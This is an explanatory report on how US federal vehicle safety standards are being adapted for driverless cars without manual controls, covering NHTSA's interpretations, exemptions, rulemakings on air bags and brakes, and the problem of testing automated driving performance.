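# NHTSA's safety standards for vehicles without manual controls

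## How US vehicle safety standards work and where they assume a human driver

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), an agency of the US Department of Transportation, writes the safety rules that every new motor vehicle in the country must meet. Each rule is a numbered Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) that sets minimum performance for a vehicle or a piece of its equipment, such as brakes, lamps or seat belts. Many of the standards date from a time when nobody had reason to plan for a car without a steering wheel, pedals or a human driver, but companies now build such cars. A vehicle driven only by software may brake and protect its passengers as well as any other and still fail to comply, because a standard requires a brake pedal or the official test requires a steering wheel.

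### What the Vehicle Safety Act allows NHTSA to do

NHTSA's authority comes from the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 (the Vehicle Safety Act). Under 49 U.S.C. 30111, a standard must be practicable, meet a need for motor vehicle safety, and be stated in objective terms. NHTSA explained in *Removing Regulatory Barriers for Vehicles With Automated Driving Systems* (2019) that practicability covers both technology and cost. Objectivity means that a test gives identical results under identical conditions, and that passing depends on scientific measurement rather than opinion. Good driving is much harder to test this way than stopping distance, which is one reason no FMVSS yet covers it.

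As NHTSA (2016) explained in a letter to Google, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the agency enforces the standards by testing vehicles afterwards. The government does not approve vehicles before sale. NHTSA prefers to buy its test vehicles from dealers' lots. A manufacturer need not run NHTSA's test, but it must take reasonable care, and it may not certify a vehicle if it has reason to know that the certificate is false or misleading. The published test procedure still matters because it shows the manufacturer how the agency will judge the vehicle. Without a workable procedure, NHTSA cannot verify a certificate and so has little means of enforcing the standard.

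Manufacturers are also responsible for safety defects, and NHTSA can investigate a defect and order a recall even if the vehicle meets every standard. A company may put any feature it likes on a vehicle, as long as the vehicle complies with the FMVSS and has no defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety.

Most of the relevant standards belong to one of two series. The crash-avoidance standards, numbered in the 100s, are meant to prevent crashes or make them less severe, and they cover brakes, lamps, mirrors, tires and electronic stability control. The occupant-protection standards, numbered in the 200s, are meant to limit injuries in a crash, and they cover equipment such as air bags, belts and seats.

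To change a standard, NHTSA must go through rulemaking, which can have three stages. The first is an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, in which the agency describes a problem and asks for public comment before drafting a rule. This stage is optional, and NHTSA tends to use it when it is unsure which approach to take. The agency then publishes a proposed rule with draft text, and the public comments again. Only the third stage, a final rule, changes what manufacturers must do.

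### Automated driving systems and the vehicles that cause the difficulty

An automated driving system (ADS) is hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task on a sustained basis, at least within set conditions. Those conditions, such as the roads, speeds and weather the developer built the system for, make up its operational design domain. SAE International, an engineering society, ranks driving automation by level, and ADS covers levels 3, 4 and 5. At level 3, a person must be ready to take over when the system signals. Level 4 and 5 systems need no such person, but a level 4 system is limited to its operational design domain, while a level 5 system has no such limit.

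Removing a vehicle's manual controls creates a compliance problem, but installing an ADS does not by itself. The existing standards neither regulate an ADS's driving nor forbid its installation, and NHTSA stressed in 2019 that a vehicle with an ADS poses no special certification difficulty if it keeps manual controls and conventional seating. This is why Waymo, the market leader, needs no special federal permission for its robotaxi fleet, while Amazon's Zoox does need it, as TTNews' *Amazon's Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis* noted, because its vehicles lack steering wheels and pedals.

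### Three ways in which a standard assumes a driver

Some provisions name the driver or the driver's seat. NHTSA's regulations define the driver as the occupant sitting "immediately behind the steering control system". FMVSS No. 104, on windshield wipers, uses a reference line that runs through the center of the driver's seat. A vehicle without manual controls has no such seat, so the line cannot be drawn.

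Other standards require a control that a person works by hand or foot. Under FMVSS No. 135, on the brakes of light vehicles, the service brakes (the ordinary ones, not the parking brake) "shall be activated by means of a foot control". FMVSS No. 108, on lamps, requires a headlamp beam switch that the driver can operate with a simple movement of the hand or foot. These requirements apply even though software could apply the brakes or dim the lamps faster.

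A standard may also rely on a manual control in its test without requiring the vehicle to have one. FMVSS No. 126 covers electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a car from skidding out of the driver's control. In the test, a programmable machine turns the steering wheel by exact amounts at set times, and the procedure refers throughout to the steering wheel's angle. If a car has no steering wheel, NHTSA cannot carry out this test, and the manufacturer does not know how the agency would test the car.

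NHTSA agreed with Google in 2016 that no FMVSS expressly requires a steering wheel, and the agency's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, repeated the point in July 2026. Many people still believe that the standards require one. *US to Explore Allowing Driverless Cars Without Steering Wheels* (2026), an article by a Bloomberg reporter in Claims Journal, describes NHTSA as willing to consider ending such a requirement. In an interview in Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026), Morrison said that the rules contain only "some indirect references" to the wheel. One is in the stability-control test, and another is in FMVSS No. 108, which requires a turn signal to cancel itself when the steering wheel rotates. The lack of an express requirement helps manufacturers little in practice, because an indirect reference can block certification just as effectively.

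### The Google letter of 2016

In November 2015, Google asked NHTSA how it could certify a car with no steering wheel, accelerator or brake pedal. Google considered these controls unnecessary and argued that they could make the car less safe, because passengers might use them to override the software's decisions.

Google suggested several ways to interpret the word "driver" for a car without a human driver. NHTSA could treat the word as meaningless and the provisions that use it as inapplicable, treat the software as the driver, or interpret references to the driver's position as the left front seat, whoever sat there. In its reply of 4 February 2016, NHTSA chose to treat the software as the driver, reasoning that if no occupant can drive, the driver is "whatever (as opposed to whoever)" does the driving.

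This reading resolved some questions. For example, the software could count as the "operator" in the definition of a turn-signal unit. But for other requirements, NHTSA had no way to test compliance. FMVSS No. 101 requires that the driver be able to operate certain controls and see certain warning lights. NHTSA accepted that the software could be that driver, but said it had no procedure for checking whether software can operate a control or whether a light is visible to it. The rear-visibility standard raised the same difficulty, and its test depends on the position of the driver's eyes, which software does not have.

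That reading did not work for the brakes. NHTSA noted that Google's system had neither feet nor hands, and concluded that the car would not comply with the foot-control provision as written. Google said the car would stop safely and meet every performance requirement in the standard, but this could not change the provision's plain language. An agency may use an interpretation to clarify an existing rule, but not to make a substantive change. NHTSA would need rulemaking for that, which it admitted can be slow for a fast-moving technology, and it invited Google to apply for exemptions in the meantime.

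### The advance notice of 2019

NHTSA spent the next three years gathering views. In a petition the agency received in January 2018, General Motors sorted the requirements that assume a human driver into those for controls, driver information, and occupant protection. It argued that a car without manual controls needed to meet only the occupant protection requirements. That same month, NHTSA asked the public which standards stood in the way of such vehicles, and received roughly 100 comments. Vehicle manufacturers and technology companies wanted the agency to make full use of interpretations and exemptions in the near term. Some safety advocates said NHTSA should write new standards for the ADS before removing old ones.

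NHTSA limited its advance notice of 28 May 2019 to the crash-avoidance standards and to vehicles that have ordinary seating but no manual controls. It proposed to start by identifying the purpose of each required control. A foot brake, for example, lets drivers slow down while keeping full control of the steering, and they find it in the same place in every car. Before power brakes became common, it also let drivers apply more force than they could by hand. Some of these reasons matter less today. Depending on which reasons still applied, NHTSA could keep the requirement for all vehicles, drop it for all, keep it only for conventional vehicles, or set a different requirement for vehicles driven by software.

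Rewording the standards is the easier half of the work. NHTSA must still be able to test the vehicle, and a car without a wheel or pedals is awkward to test: someone has to get it to the track, and then make it perform a precise maneuver that it might never attempt in service. The agency asked for comment on six methods:

- operating the vehicle normally, by giving it a destination
- a built-in test mode, in which the manufacturer has programmed each maneuver
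- an external controller, through which the test engineer commands the vehicle
- simulation
- technical documents from the manufacturer
- a surrogate vehicle with human controls

Testing the vehicle in normal operation would be the most realistic method, and it might suit the tire-pressure standard, whose test consists largely of driving along a public road. But it cannot cover anything outside the operational design domain. A built-in test mode would give the engineer more control over the vehicle, though Mercedes and the Alliance of Automobile Manufacturers, an industry group, warned that it could give hackers a way in and might still fail to produce maneuvers beyond the system's design limits. NHTSA questioned what it would gain from simulation if it had to run real tests to validate the simulated ones. The agency did not commit to any of the six methods.

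NHTSA planned separate documents on occupant protection and on warning lights and indicators. The occupant protection work led to a final rule in 2022, but the agency only began proposing changes to brakes and other crash-avoidance equipment in 2026.

### Exemptions as the interim route

Until NHTSA amends a standard, a manufacturer that cannot meet it may apply for a temporary exemption under section 30113 of the Vehicle Safety Act. (Companies usually speak of a "Part 555" exemption, after the regulation that sets out the procedure.) NHTSA must find that the exemption is consistent with the public interest and with the aims of the Act. It must also find at least one of four further grounds:

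- compliance would cause substantial economic hardship to a manufacturer that has tried in good faith to comply
- the exemption would ease the development or field evaluation of a new safety feature at least as safe as the standard demands
- it would do the same for a low-emission vehicle without unreasonably lowering that vehicle's safety
- compliance would prevent the sale of a vehicle whose overall safety at least equals that of compliant vehicles

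The Act limits an exemption granted on any ground except hardship to two years at a time and to 2,500 vehicles sold in the United States in any 12-month period.

Nuro, a delivery company, obtained the first such exemption for an ADS vehicle on 11 February 2020. Its R2X was an electric vehicle with a top speed of 25 miles per hour, and it carried groceries and other goods but no people. Nuro did not need an exemption to omit the steering wheel, because low-speed vehicles have their own short standard, FMVSS No. 500, which does not require manual driving controls. NHTSA's *Nuro, Inc.; Grant of Temporary Exemption for a Low-Speed Vehicle* (2020) waived the requirements for mirrors and a windshield of approved glazing, as well as a limit on how long the backup-camera image may stay on after the vehicle leaves reverse gear. FreightWaves' *U.S. DOT green lights Nuro with first ever autonomous vehicle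 exemption* reported that the exemption covered up to 5,000 vehicles.

NHTSA's reasoning in that case shows that an exemption may reveal little about how well a vehicle drives. The agency compared an R2X that met the three requirements with one that did not. Neither version carried anyone, so mirrors and safety glass would have protected nobody, and NHTSA found the exempt version at least as safe. Both versions had the same ADS, so the comparison did not assess how well the software drove. NHTSA did attach reporting duties and other terms that last for the useful life of the vehicles, and it could end the exemption if Nuro broke them.

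Zoox's case was harder because its robotaxi carries passengers and falls under the full set of standards. The company first tried to self-certify the vehicle, and NHTSA opened an investigation in 2022. Zoox later maintained that it had certified in good faith on a reasonable reading of the standards, but acknowledged the agency's view that the standards required hand and foot controls, wipers and mirrors. The dispute ended in 2025 when NHTSA granted an exemption for demonstration use under a different section of the Act. Just Auto reported that Zoox had to remove or conceal any claim that the vehicles met all applicable standards.

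Zoox applied for a section 30113 exemption on 22 August 2025 so that it could run a commercial service. *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption From Various Requirements* (2026), NHTSA's request for comment in the Federal Register, shows that the agency questioned the company about its ADS and operations as well as the vehicle's design. NHTSA (2026) announced the grant on 30 July, effective from 31 July 2026 through 31 July 2028. The agency granted the exemption on the basis of equal overall safety. It exempts Zoox from parts of eight standards: defrosting, wipers, lamps, rear visibility, brakes, interior impact, glazing and crash protection.

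The limit is 2,500 vehicles a year, according to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*, though some press reports gave that figure for the whole two years. Zoox also operates under authorizations that NHTSA can widen as the technology matures. Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*, a law firm's summary of the conditions, lists trained remote assistants on call at all times, no driving in adverse weather and no unaccompanied passengers under eight. Zoox must file monthly reports on events such as lane departures and traffic citations, and NHTSA can order the whole fleet to stop if it sees an imminent safety risk. These terms go well beyond equipment such as mirrors and pedals and let NHTSA supervise how one company's vehicles drive, although it has no general standard for driving.

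NHTSA has also made exemptions easier to use. An interim rule announced with the Zoox decision lets it extend an exemption to vehicles built before the grant. The cap is still a serious constraint. Amazon hopes eventually to build up to 10,000 Zoox robotaxis a year, according to ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026), four times what the exemption allows. NHTSA expects that individual exemptions may no longer be necessary once it rewrites the standards.

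## Rewriting the rules for air bags, brakes, displays and lamps

NHTSA began with the standards that protect people in a crash. Its final rule of 30 March 2022, *Occupant Protection for Vehicles With Automated Driving Systems*, adapted the 200-series standards to vehicles without manual controls. The agency had proposed the rule exactly two years earlier and received 45 comments. It wanted to keep the same level of protection and change as little of the existing text as possible.

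The rule depends on a new term, "manually operated driving controls", which means a system of controls that an occupant uses for "real-time, sustained, manual manipulation" of the vehicle's steering or speed. The controls must be in a position where an occupant can use them, whether or not anyone is doing so. The term excludes equipment for driving the vehicle from outside, because the person using it is not an occupant.

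NHTSA built its other definitions on this one. A driver's seat is a seat with immediate access to manually operated driving controls, and any other seat is a passenger seat. Only a vehicle with such controls must have a driver's seat. NHTSA also replaced "driver's side" with "left side", and "steering wheel" with "steering control", since some steering controls look more like an airplane's yoke than a wheel.

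The agency chose not to change the definition of "driver". Under the 2022 rule, whether a seat counts as the driver's seat depends only on the equipment within reach of it, so the rule avoids the difficulties of the Google letter, which treated the software as the driver.

### The front left seat

In an ordinary car, FMVSS No. 208 requires a lap and shoulder belt and a frontal air bag at both front outboard seats, the ones nearest the doors. NHTSA tests both seats with adult-sized dummies in a frontal crash. The two seats have the same requirements for protecting adults but different ones for protecting children.

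An air bag that inflates with enough force to protect an adult can kill a small child who is too close to it. The right front seat must therefore have an "advanced" air bag, which either turns off when it detects a young child or inflates in a way less likely to cause serious injury. To test the detection, NHTSA places child dummies on the passenger seat, some in child seats and others unbelted in sitting, kneeling, standing or lying positions. If the manufacturer relies on gentler inflation, NHTSA places an unbelted child dummy against the instrument panel and fires the air bag.

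The driver's seat does not have to pass these tests because children should not be driving. NHTSA checks the driver's air bag with a dummy the size of a small woman, placed against the steering wheel.

Once the steering wheel is gone, a child may well sit on the left. The rule makes that seat a passenger seat, and NHTSA applies the right seat's requirements and tests in mirror image. The manufacturer must now provide:

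- an advanced air bag that passes the child-dummy tests
- a belt that locks to hold a child seat in place, which a driver's seat does not need
- a separate indicator showing whether that seat's air bag is off
- head-impact protection on the part of the instrument panel that was exempt because of the steering wheel

California's transportation agency asked for research to confirm that safety would not suffer. NHTSA replied that almost 30 years of experience showed no difference in adult protection between the driver's and front passenger's seats, and that a manufacturer could install identical designs on both sides of the car. This is convincing for a seat in the driver's usual position, but NHTSA had to add requirements for front rows with fewer than two outboard seats, the ones near the doors. A lone center seat must have a lap and shoulder belt and an advanced air bag. If the row has two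 center seats and no outboard seats, only one needs the air bag, because NHTSA did not yet know how far apart two air bags must be to work safely.

NHTSA also stopped applying two other standards to vehicles without a steering control, where they have no purpose. FMVSS No. 203 protects the driver from hitting the steering control, and FMVSS No. 204 limits how far a crash can push it back toward the driver. No commenter opposed the change. FMVSS No. 201, the general standard on interior impacts, still protects anyone sitting where the driver would have been.

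### Dual-mode vehicles and vehicles that carry only goods

A dual-mode vehicle can drive itself or let a person drive, and its steering wheel may fold away. The front left seat is a driver's seat when the wheel is out and a passenger seat when it is stowed. The manufacturer must certify the vehicle with the wheel in both positions, and NHTSA may test either or both. Otherwise, a vehicle could comply with the wheel out but leave a child without air-bag protection when it is stowed.

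If the steering wheel stays deployed while the software drives, the seat remains a driver's seat, and a child might still sit in it. NHTSA had proposed requiring that the vehicle be unable to move if it detected a child there. Disability groups objected that this could shut out adults of short stature. The agency knew of no production-ready sensor that could tell a six-year-old from an adult of similar size. It dropped the requirement until it had done more research, which leaves a gap in the protection of children.

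Vehicles that carry only goods count as trucks in NHTSA's regulations, so the occupant-protection standards used to apply to them even though they had no occupants. NHTSA limited the relevant standards to trucks "designed to carry at least one person". Its earlier wording, trucks with at least one designated seating position, might have let a manufacturer avoid the crash-protection requirements by fitting out a truck for wheelchair users.

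Some commenters worried about people outside these vehicles. California suggested that safety glass might protect pedestrians and cyclists, but NHTSA found no crash data or research to confirm this. Nuro argued that delivery vehicles would be smaller and lighter than ordinary cars and so less dangerous to hit. NHTSA was not persuaded, because the exclusion has no weight limit and a manufacturer might accept more risk to other road users to protect its cargo. The agency continued its research on collisions between such vehicles and ordinary cars.

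### Savings, objections and unfinished work

NHTSA estimated that the rule would save $995 per vehicle, after subtracting the cost of extra safety equipment on the left side. To estimate total savings, it used a government scenario in which vehicles driven only by software make up 31% of new light-vehicle sales in 2050, or about 5.8 million vehicles. Discounted to 2022, the savings for that year would be $2.5 billion at a 3% rate or $0.9 billion at 7%. If the share were 1%, they would be about $60 million at 3% or $20 million at 7%. NHTSA had reliable information on the cost of the equipment, but the totals depend almost entirely on how many of these vehicles people buy.

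Several safety groups objected to the agency's priorities. The Center for Auto Safety wanted manual controls to stay until companies proved that vehicles with an ADS were at least as safe as others. The National Safety Council called the rule premature. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety said that NHTSA was creating a path to market without rules for how the software should behave.

NHTSA replied that the 2022 rule alone did not open the market, because vehicles with ordinary controls did not need the rule and vehicles without them might still need an exemption from the crash-avoidance standards. That answer was fair at the time, but it gets weaker as the agency removes the crash-avoidance obstacles too.

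The rule covers only forward-facing front seats. NHTSA said it needed more research on rear-facing seats and on "campfire" seating, in which passengers face one another, because the crash risks are different. Zoox's robotaxi has seats that face each other, and in 2026 the company still needed exemptions from parts of three occupant-protection standards.

### The crash-avoidance proposals of 2026

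In 2026, NHTSA turned to the crash-avoidance standards, proposing to relax requirements for vehicles without manually operated driving controls. Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis, identified the 2022 definition of those controls as the basis for the changes. Any vehicle that has them must still meet the existing requirements, even if it also has an ADS.

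Apart from the brake proposal, the changes are fairly simple:

- **Shift display:** NHTSA's *Modernization of FMVSS No. 102 To Accommodate ADS-Equipped Vehicles* (2026) would drop the display of the selected gear, whose purpose is to prevent a human driver's shifting errors.
- **Defrosting and wiping:** NHTSA's *Modernization of FMVSS No. 103 and FMVSS No. 104* (2026) would make exceptions to the standards for clearing the windshield.
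- **Tire placards:** NHTSA's *Modernization of FMVSS No. 110 To Accommodate ADS-Equipped Vehicles* (2026) would let a manufacturer put the placard on the left side of a vehicle that has no driver's side.
- **Lighting:** A proposal that NHTSA announced on 23 October 2026 would amend FMVSS No. 108 and allow optional cyan lamps on vehicles with an ADS.

NHTSA published 14 final rules on 3 June 2026 that were separate from the proposals for vehicles without manual controls. According to Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026), these rules removed obsolete text that the agency had proposed in May 2025 to delete. One of them amended the steering-control displacement standard.

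NHTSA had not yet proposed changes to the mirror requirements in late June, when Sidley listed FMVSS No. 111, on rear visibility, and FMVSS No. 101, on controls and displays, as candidates for later changes. Zoox's exemption covers parts of No. 111, so a company with a similar design would still need an exemption even if NHTSA adopted all the proposals above.

### Brakes without a pedal

The brake proposal of 26 June 2026 addresses the requirement for a foot control in FMVSS No. 135, which Google could not satisfy in 2016. Under the proposal, a vehicle without manually operated driving controls would need neither a brake pedal nor a hand or foot control for the parking brake. NHTSA now shares Google's concern that a passenger could override the software by pressing a pedal. The standards do not require an accelerator pedal, as NHTSA confirmed to Commercial Carrier Journal for its article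 *DOT ready to put the brakes on brake pedal requirement*.

On-board systems would have to apply the brakes instead, and a remote operator could not be the only source of the braking signal. The proposal defines a "service brake control" for these vehicles as the component that turns an electronic command into a mechanical input to the brakes, such as a linear actuator, which pushes or pulls in a straight line.

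Vehicles without a brake pedal need a new starting point for measuring stopping distance. Currently, the measurement begins when the driver or a test machine applies force to the pedal. For these vehicles, it would begin when the ADS transmits the electronic braking command, according to another law firm's analysis, Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). NHTSA regards the two starting points as functionally equivalent. Any lag between the command and the brakes' response would add to the measured stopping distance.

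The stopping-distance limits would stay the same. With cold brakes, a car traveling at 100 km/h must stop within 70 meters. Ganesh Shete, a vehicle compliance specialist writing in Automotive Testing Technology International, also cites a limit of 89 meters for hot brakes, which the car must meet in at least one of two consecutive stops.

This test leaves out the distance a car travels while its software recognizes a danger and sends a braking command. Suppose that a car is traveling at 100 km/h when a pedestrian steps into the road 70 meters ahead, and that the software takes one second to recognize the danger and send the command. The car travels about 28 meters before the measurement begins. If it then stops in exactly 70 meters, it passes the test, but it has traveled about 98 meters since the pedestrian appeared. Assuming steady braking, it would still be moving at about 63 km/h when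 it reached the pedestrian.

The software could take three seconds to send the braking command, or never send it, and the brakes would still comply. The existing test also leaves out a human driver's reaction time, but states license human drivers. In a passage that Sidley quotes, NHTSA acknowledges that its proposal does not cover "whether the vehicle's brakes are actuated appropriately given a specific driving scenario". The agency said in its announcement, *Trump's Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs*, that it was developing requirements for driving performance separately.

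Even the brake test raises practical questions. Engineers can measure pedal force in any car with a pedal, but electronic braking commands differ between manufacturers. A command may specify a rate of deceleration, a braking torque or an actuator position. NHTSA would use the manufacturer's own specification in place of the pedal force. Shete points out that there is no agreed electronic equivalent of a driver's panic stop, and that outside laboratories would need access to proprietary details of the vehicle's signals. A manufacturer would gain little by specifying a weak command, since its car must still stop within 70 meters, but NHTSA could not run the test without the company's help.

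Brakes lose some grip as they heat up, and an automated controller may compensate by raising the pressure. Shete notes that the proposal doesn't specify whether this compensation should stay on during the test. Leaving it on measures how the whole system would perform on the road, while turning it off lets engineers see how much the brakes themselves have faded.

### Parking brakes and warning lights

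The parking-brake changes would also affect conventional cars. FMVSS No. 135 now requires a friction-type parking brake, a rule that dates from when parking brakes might have to serve as emergency brakes. NHTSA would allow other designs, such as a mechanical lock on the drivetrain. The brake would still have to hold the vehicle for five minutes on a 20% slope, facing uphill or downhill. It would also have to stay engaged by purely mechanical means, so that a loss of electrical power could not release it.

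In a vehicle without manual controls, the brake warning light would have to be visible from every seat. NHTSA reasons that passengers need to know about a brake fault to decide whether to use the vehicle. This goes further than the 2022 rule, which requires the air-bag indicator to be visible only from the front outboard seats. The light would no longer have to come on when the parking brake is applied, because the ADS monitors that brake. NHTSA also asked whether a phone notification or another in-vehicle alert might inform passengers better than a light.

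### How a passenger would stop the car

The proposal would remove the brake pedal without requiring another way for a passenger to stop the car. A manufacturer could provide a stop button, but it would not count as part of the braking system the standard regulates. NHTSA said it was "taking no position at this time" on how a passenger should be able to direct the vehicle to stop, or how the ADS should respond. For now, it would rely on its power to act against safety defects and leave the question to future ADS performance standards.

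The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA), which represents the officials responsible for driver licensing and vehicle registration, asked NHTSA to settle how a passenger's stop control and the automated brakes would work together before removing the requirement for manual controls. In comments of 26 August 2026, AAMVA (2026) argued that passengers and first responders need manual brakes in an emergency, especially when a vehicle has stopped working. NHTSA had extended the comment period by 30 days at the request of the law firm Varnum.

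AAMVA's concern about first responders is hard to dismiss. NHTSA's main safety argument for removing the pedal is that a passenger might interfere with the software while it is driving. That argument does not apply to a firefighter who has to secure a disabled car after the software has failed. A control that only signals the ADS to stop would not help the firefighter. NHTSA could require a separate emergency control without bringing back the pedal, but it has not proposed one, so manufacturers would have no common standard to follow.

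## Testing how well the software drives

A driverless car with excellent brakes and air bags can still run a red light. In an advance notice of 3 December 2020, NHTSA asked for the first time how it might regulate the driving itself. Its earlier notices had mostly concerned the design of vehicles without manual controls, and NHTSA (2020) called the new one "a significant departure". The agency asked the public 25 questions but did not propose a standard. The questions were about a safety "framework", which might include guidance, consumer ratings and reporting duties, and might eventually lead to new FMVSS.

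NHTSA sorted the possible tools into engineering measures and process measures. An engineering measure is a metric, threshold or test of how the ADS performs, such as whether the car stops for a dummy pedestrian. A process measure is a practice for finding and reducing risk while a company designs and updates the system. An FMVSS normally uses engineering measures, because NHTSA can test a finished vehicle against them. But the agency acknowledged that testing a vehicle once cannot show whether it will stay reliable for years or how it will handle very rare situations.

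### Sensing, perception, planning and control

NHTSA wanted to focus on four functions of an ADS. Suppose a car is traveling down a city street at 50 km/h when a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van.

In **sensing**, cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) collect raw information about the pedestrian once the van is no longer in the way. In **perception**, the software interprets that information. It must recognize that the new shape is a person and not a shadow or a plastic bag, and work out where the person is and how fast they are moving. In **planning**, the software predicts where the pedestrian will be over the next few seconds and chooses a response, such as braking hard or steering into an empty lane. **Control** carries out the plan by sending commands to the brakes and steering, and adjusts them as the car slows.

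The car travels about 14 meters every second, so it goes about 7 meters farther if any of these functions is delayed by half a second. A mistake in any of them can also cause the same collision, for example if the lens is dirty or the software wrongly predicts that the pedestrian will stop at the curb. A track test of the whole car would show that it hit the dummy but not why, and the proposed brake test would cover only what happens after the braking command. In a March 2026 report to Congress, NHTSA (2026) described research on how individual subsystems fail, including a completed study of degraded sensors.

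NHTSA accepted that the four functions are not enough for safety. An ADS must also detect its own faults, respond to police officers and firefighters, and install software updates correctly. People outside the car need to know what it is about to do. They can often tell from a human driver's eye contact or gestures, but an empty electric car may look parked when it is ready to move.

### Obstacle courses, simulation and safe distances

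One idea in the notice was an obstacle course on which the car would meet dummy vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists. NHTSA could vary their speed, size, distance and angle of approach, as well as the weather and traffic, within the car's operational design domain. It could also check that the ADS does not operate outside that domain. NHTSA thought such a course might be necessary but probably not sufficient, since no course could reproduce everything that happens on a road.

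Developers combine track tests, public-road tests and simulation. If a car has an awkward encounter on the road, engineers can recreate it in simulation, change the details many times, and then try some of the versions on a track. NHTSA is studying simulation as a complement to other tests. It is also developing augmented-reality tests, which mix virtual and physical objects. In such a test, a real car might have to brake for a virtual pedestrian.

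Another approach is to measure how close a car comes to danger even when it does not crash. NHTSA researchers published the Instantaneous Safety Metric in 2017. It uses a snapshot of traffic to calculate the paths that each road user could physically follow over a short period by steering, braking or accelerating. The more combinations of paths that end in a crash, the riskier the situation. This requires a lot of computation. A later version, MPrISM, assumes that the car being assessed makes the best possible choices and everyone else makes the worst, and can run on real-time data.

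Companies have proposed models of their own. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, from Intel's subsidiary Mobileye, turns common-sense rules of driving into mathematics. Its rule for following another car says, in simplified form:

safe gap = distance covered before braking starts + own braking distance − braking distance of the car in front

Suppose both cars are traveling at 20 meters per second (72 km/h). The following car takes half a second to respond and then slows by 5 meters per second every second, while the car in front can slow by 8. The following car travels 10 meters before it brakes and 40 meters while braking, and the car in front travels 25 meters while braking, so the safe gap is 10 + 40 − 25 = 25 meters. If the car in front can slow by only 6, the gap shrinks to about 17 meters. A regulator that adopted the model would have to choose the response time and braking rates, and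 very cautious choices could leave gaps so large that other drivers keep cutting in.

NHTSA suggested that an FMVSS might require an ADS to drive defensively in this way throughout its operational design domain. It also cited the Safety Force Field, a similar model from the chip company NVIDIA. The agency recognized that much would depend on how well a company implemented the model. For example, a rule about following distance is of little use if the perception software doesn't detect the car in front.

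### More flexible standards

NHTSA could write the requirements on an "if-equipped" basis, so that they would apply to any vehicle with an ADS without requiring anyone to install one. Similarly, it set standards to prevent electric shock and explosion in electric and natural-gas vehicles without requiring manufacturers to build them.

The agency also wanted to avoid tying a standard to today's equipment. The existing brake standard has separate requirements for when power assistance fails. If NHTSA treated sensors the same way, it might need different rules for camera, radar and lidar failures, and would have to amend them whenever the technology changed. It preferred general but objective requirements for what the vehicle can do.

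Operational design domains make a common standard harder to write. If an ADS can drive only below 30 miles per hour, it makes sense to test it below that speed, and perhaps to require that it stay below that speed until an update enables it to drive faster. But two systems may have almost no operating conditions in common, in which case few tests would suit both.

Without setting a standard, NHTSA could add driving tests to the New Car Assessment Program, which publishes safety ratings for car buyers. The program began testing rollover resistance in 2001, which encouraged manufacturers to install electronic stability control. When NHTSA proposed to require it, 29% of 2006 model-year vehicles already had it. Ratings would probably have less effect on robotaxis, since passengers do not buy the cars.

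### Why NHTSA considered a standard premature

To write an FMVSS, NHTSA normally uses crash data to identify a problem and then tests solutions on vehicles it has bought. In 2020, nobody could buy a vehicle with an ADS in the United States, and the agency had no meaningful data from mature systems on the road. It feared that a standard written without such data would measure the wrong thing, hold back useful technology and give the public a false sense of security. NHTSA also suggested that the Vehicle Safety Act might prohibit a "precautionary" standard, because the agency could not yet show that such a standard would be practicable, objective and necessary for safety.

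NHTSA had made this kind of mistake before, when it required trucks and buses with air brakes to stop in much shorter distances than existing vehicles could manage, without locking their wheels. In practice, manufacturers had to develop antilock devices, which proved unreliable. The combination of more powerful brakes and faulty antilock devices made drivers more likely to lose control, and some trucks' brakes failed entirely. In 1978, a federal appeals court struck down the requirements, ruling that they had been neither reasonable nor practicable when they took effect.

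This is a good argument against making companies install unproven equipment, but a weaker one against an if-equipped driving test. The truck manufacturers had to put the new devices on the road, whereas a company whose ADS fails a driving test can keep working on it. Developers might still concentrate on the test at the expense of other situations. NHTSA also acknowledged that the law lets it require technology that does not yet exist.

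Waiting to set a driving standard also has a drawback. Until one exists, NHTSA must rely mainly on its power to act on defects, which it often uses only after something has gone wrong on a public road.

The lack of data is also less of an obstacle than it was in 2020. Waymo now runs a large commercial service, and NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) counts 517 reports of alleged crashes involving an ADS from June to December 2025. These reports give the agency cases to study, though the count alone does not show who was at fault or how far the vehicles drove. Buying test vehicles is still a problem, because dealers do not sell Waymo robotaxis.

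### Why an objective driving test is hard to write

Some traffic laws are easy to turn into a test. NHTSA noted in 2020 that a car can compare its speed with the posted limit, but that determining whether it is driving recklessly or too fast for the conditions is much harder.

Even a simple pedestrian test may not show how well the software drives. Suppose NHTSA announces that an adult dummy will step out from the right, in daylight, 40 meters ahead of the car. A developer could tune its software to that exact situation, and the car might pass without getting any better at stopping for a child who runs out from the left at dusk.

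NHTSA could vary the test to prevent this, but varying just five conditions, with ten settings for each, would produce 100,000 combinations. The manufacturer would have to certify that its car could pass any of them, while NHTSA would try only a few and might give one company a harder selection than another. Using the same secret selection for everyone would be fairer, but an FMVSS must give manufacturers reasonable notice of what it requires and how NHTSA will check it.

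Tests of an ADS are also difficult to repeat because, unlike the machine that steers in the stability-control test, an ADS makes its own decisions. A cautious one may slow down near a parked van and arrive after the dummy has crossed. Engineers could release the dummy when the car reaches a certain point, but the slower car would then have an easier test. That may be the right result, since slowing down there is part of driving well.

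A manufacturer certifies a vehicle before selling it, but a software update may change how it drives a few weeks later. NHTSA pointed out that the operational design domain could be entirely different after some years. An update that improves driving at night might make the car worse at something else, and a test result is direct evidence only about the version that NHTSA tested.

### How much a clean record proves

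NHTSA asked in 2020 whether it should judge an ADS by precise rules or by statistics gathered over millions of miles. Statistics matter either way, because passing a test a few times does not show that a car will nearly always pass it.

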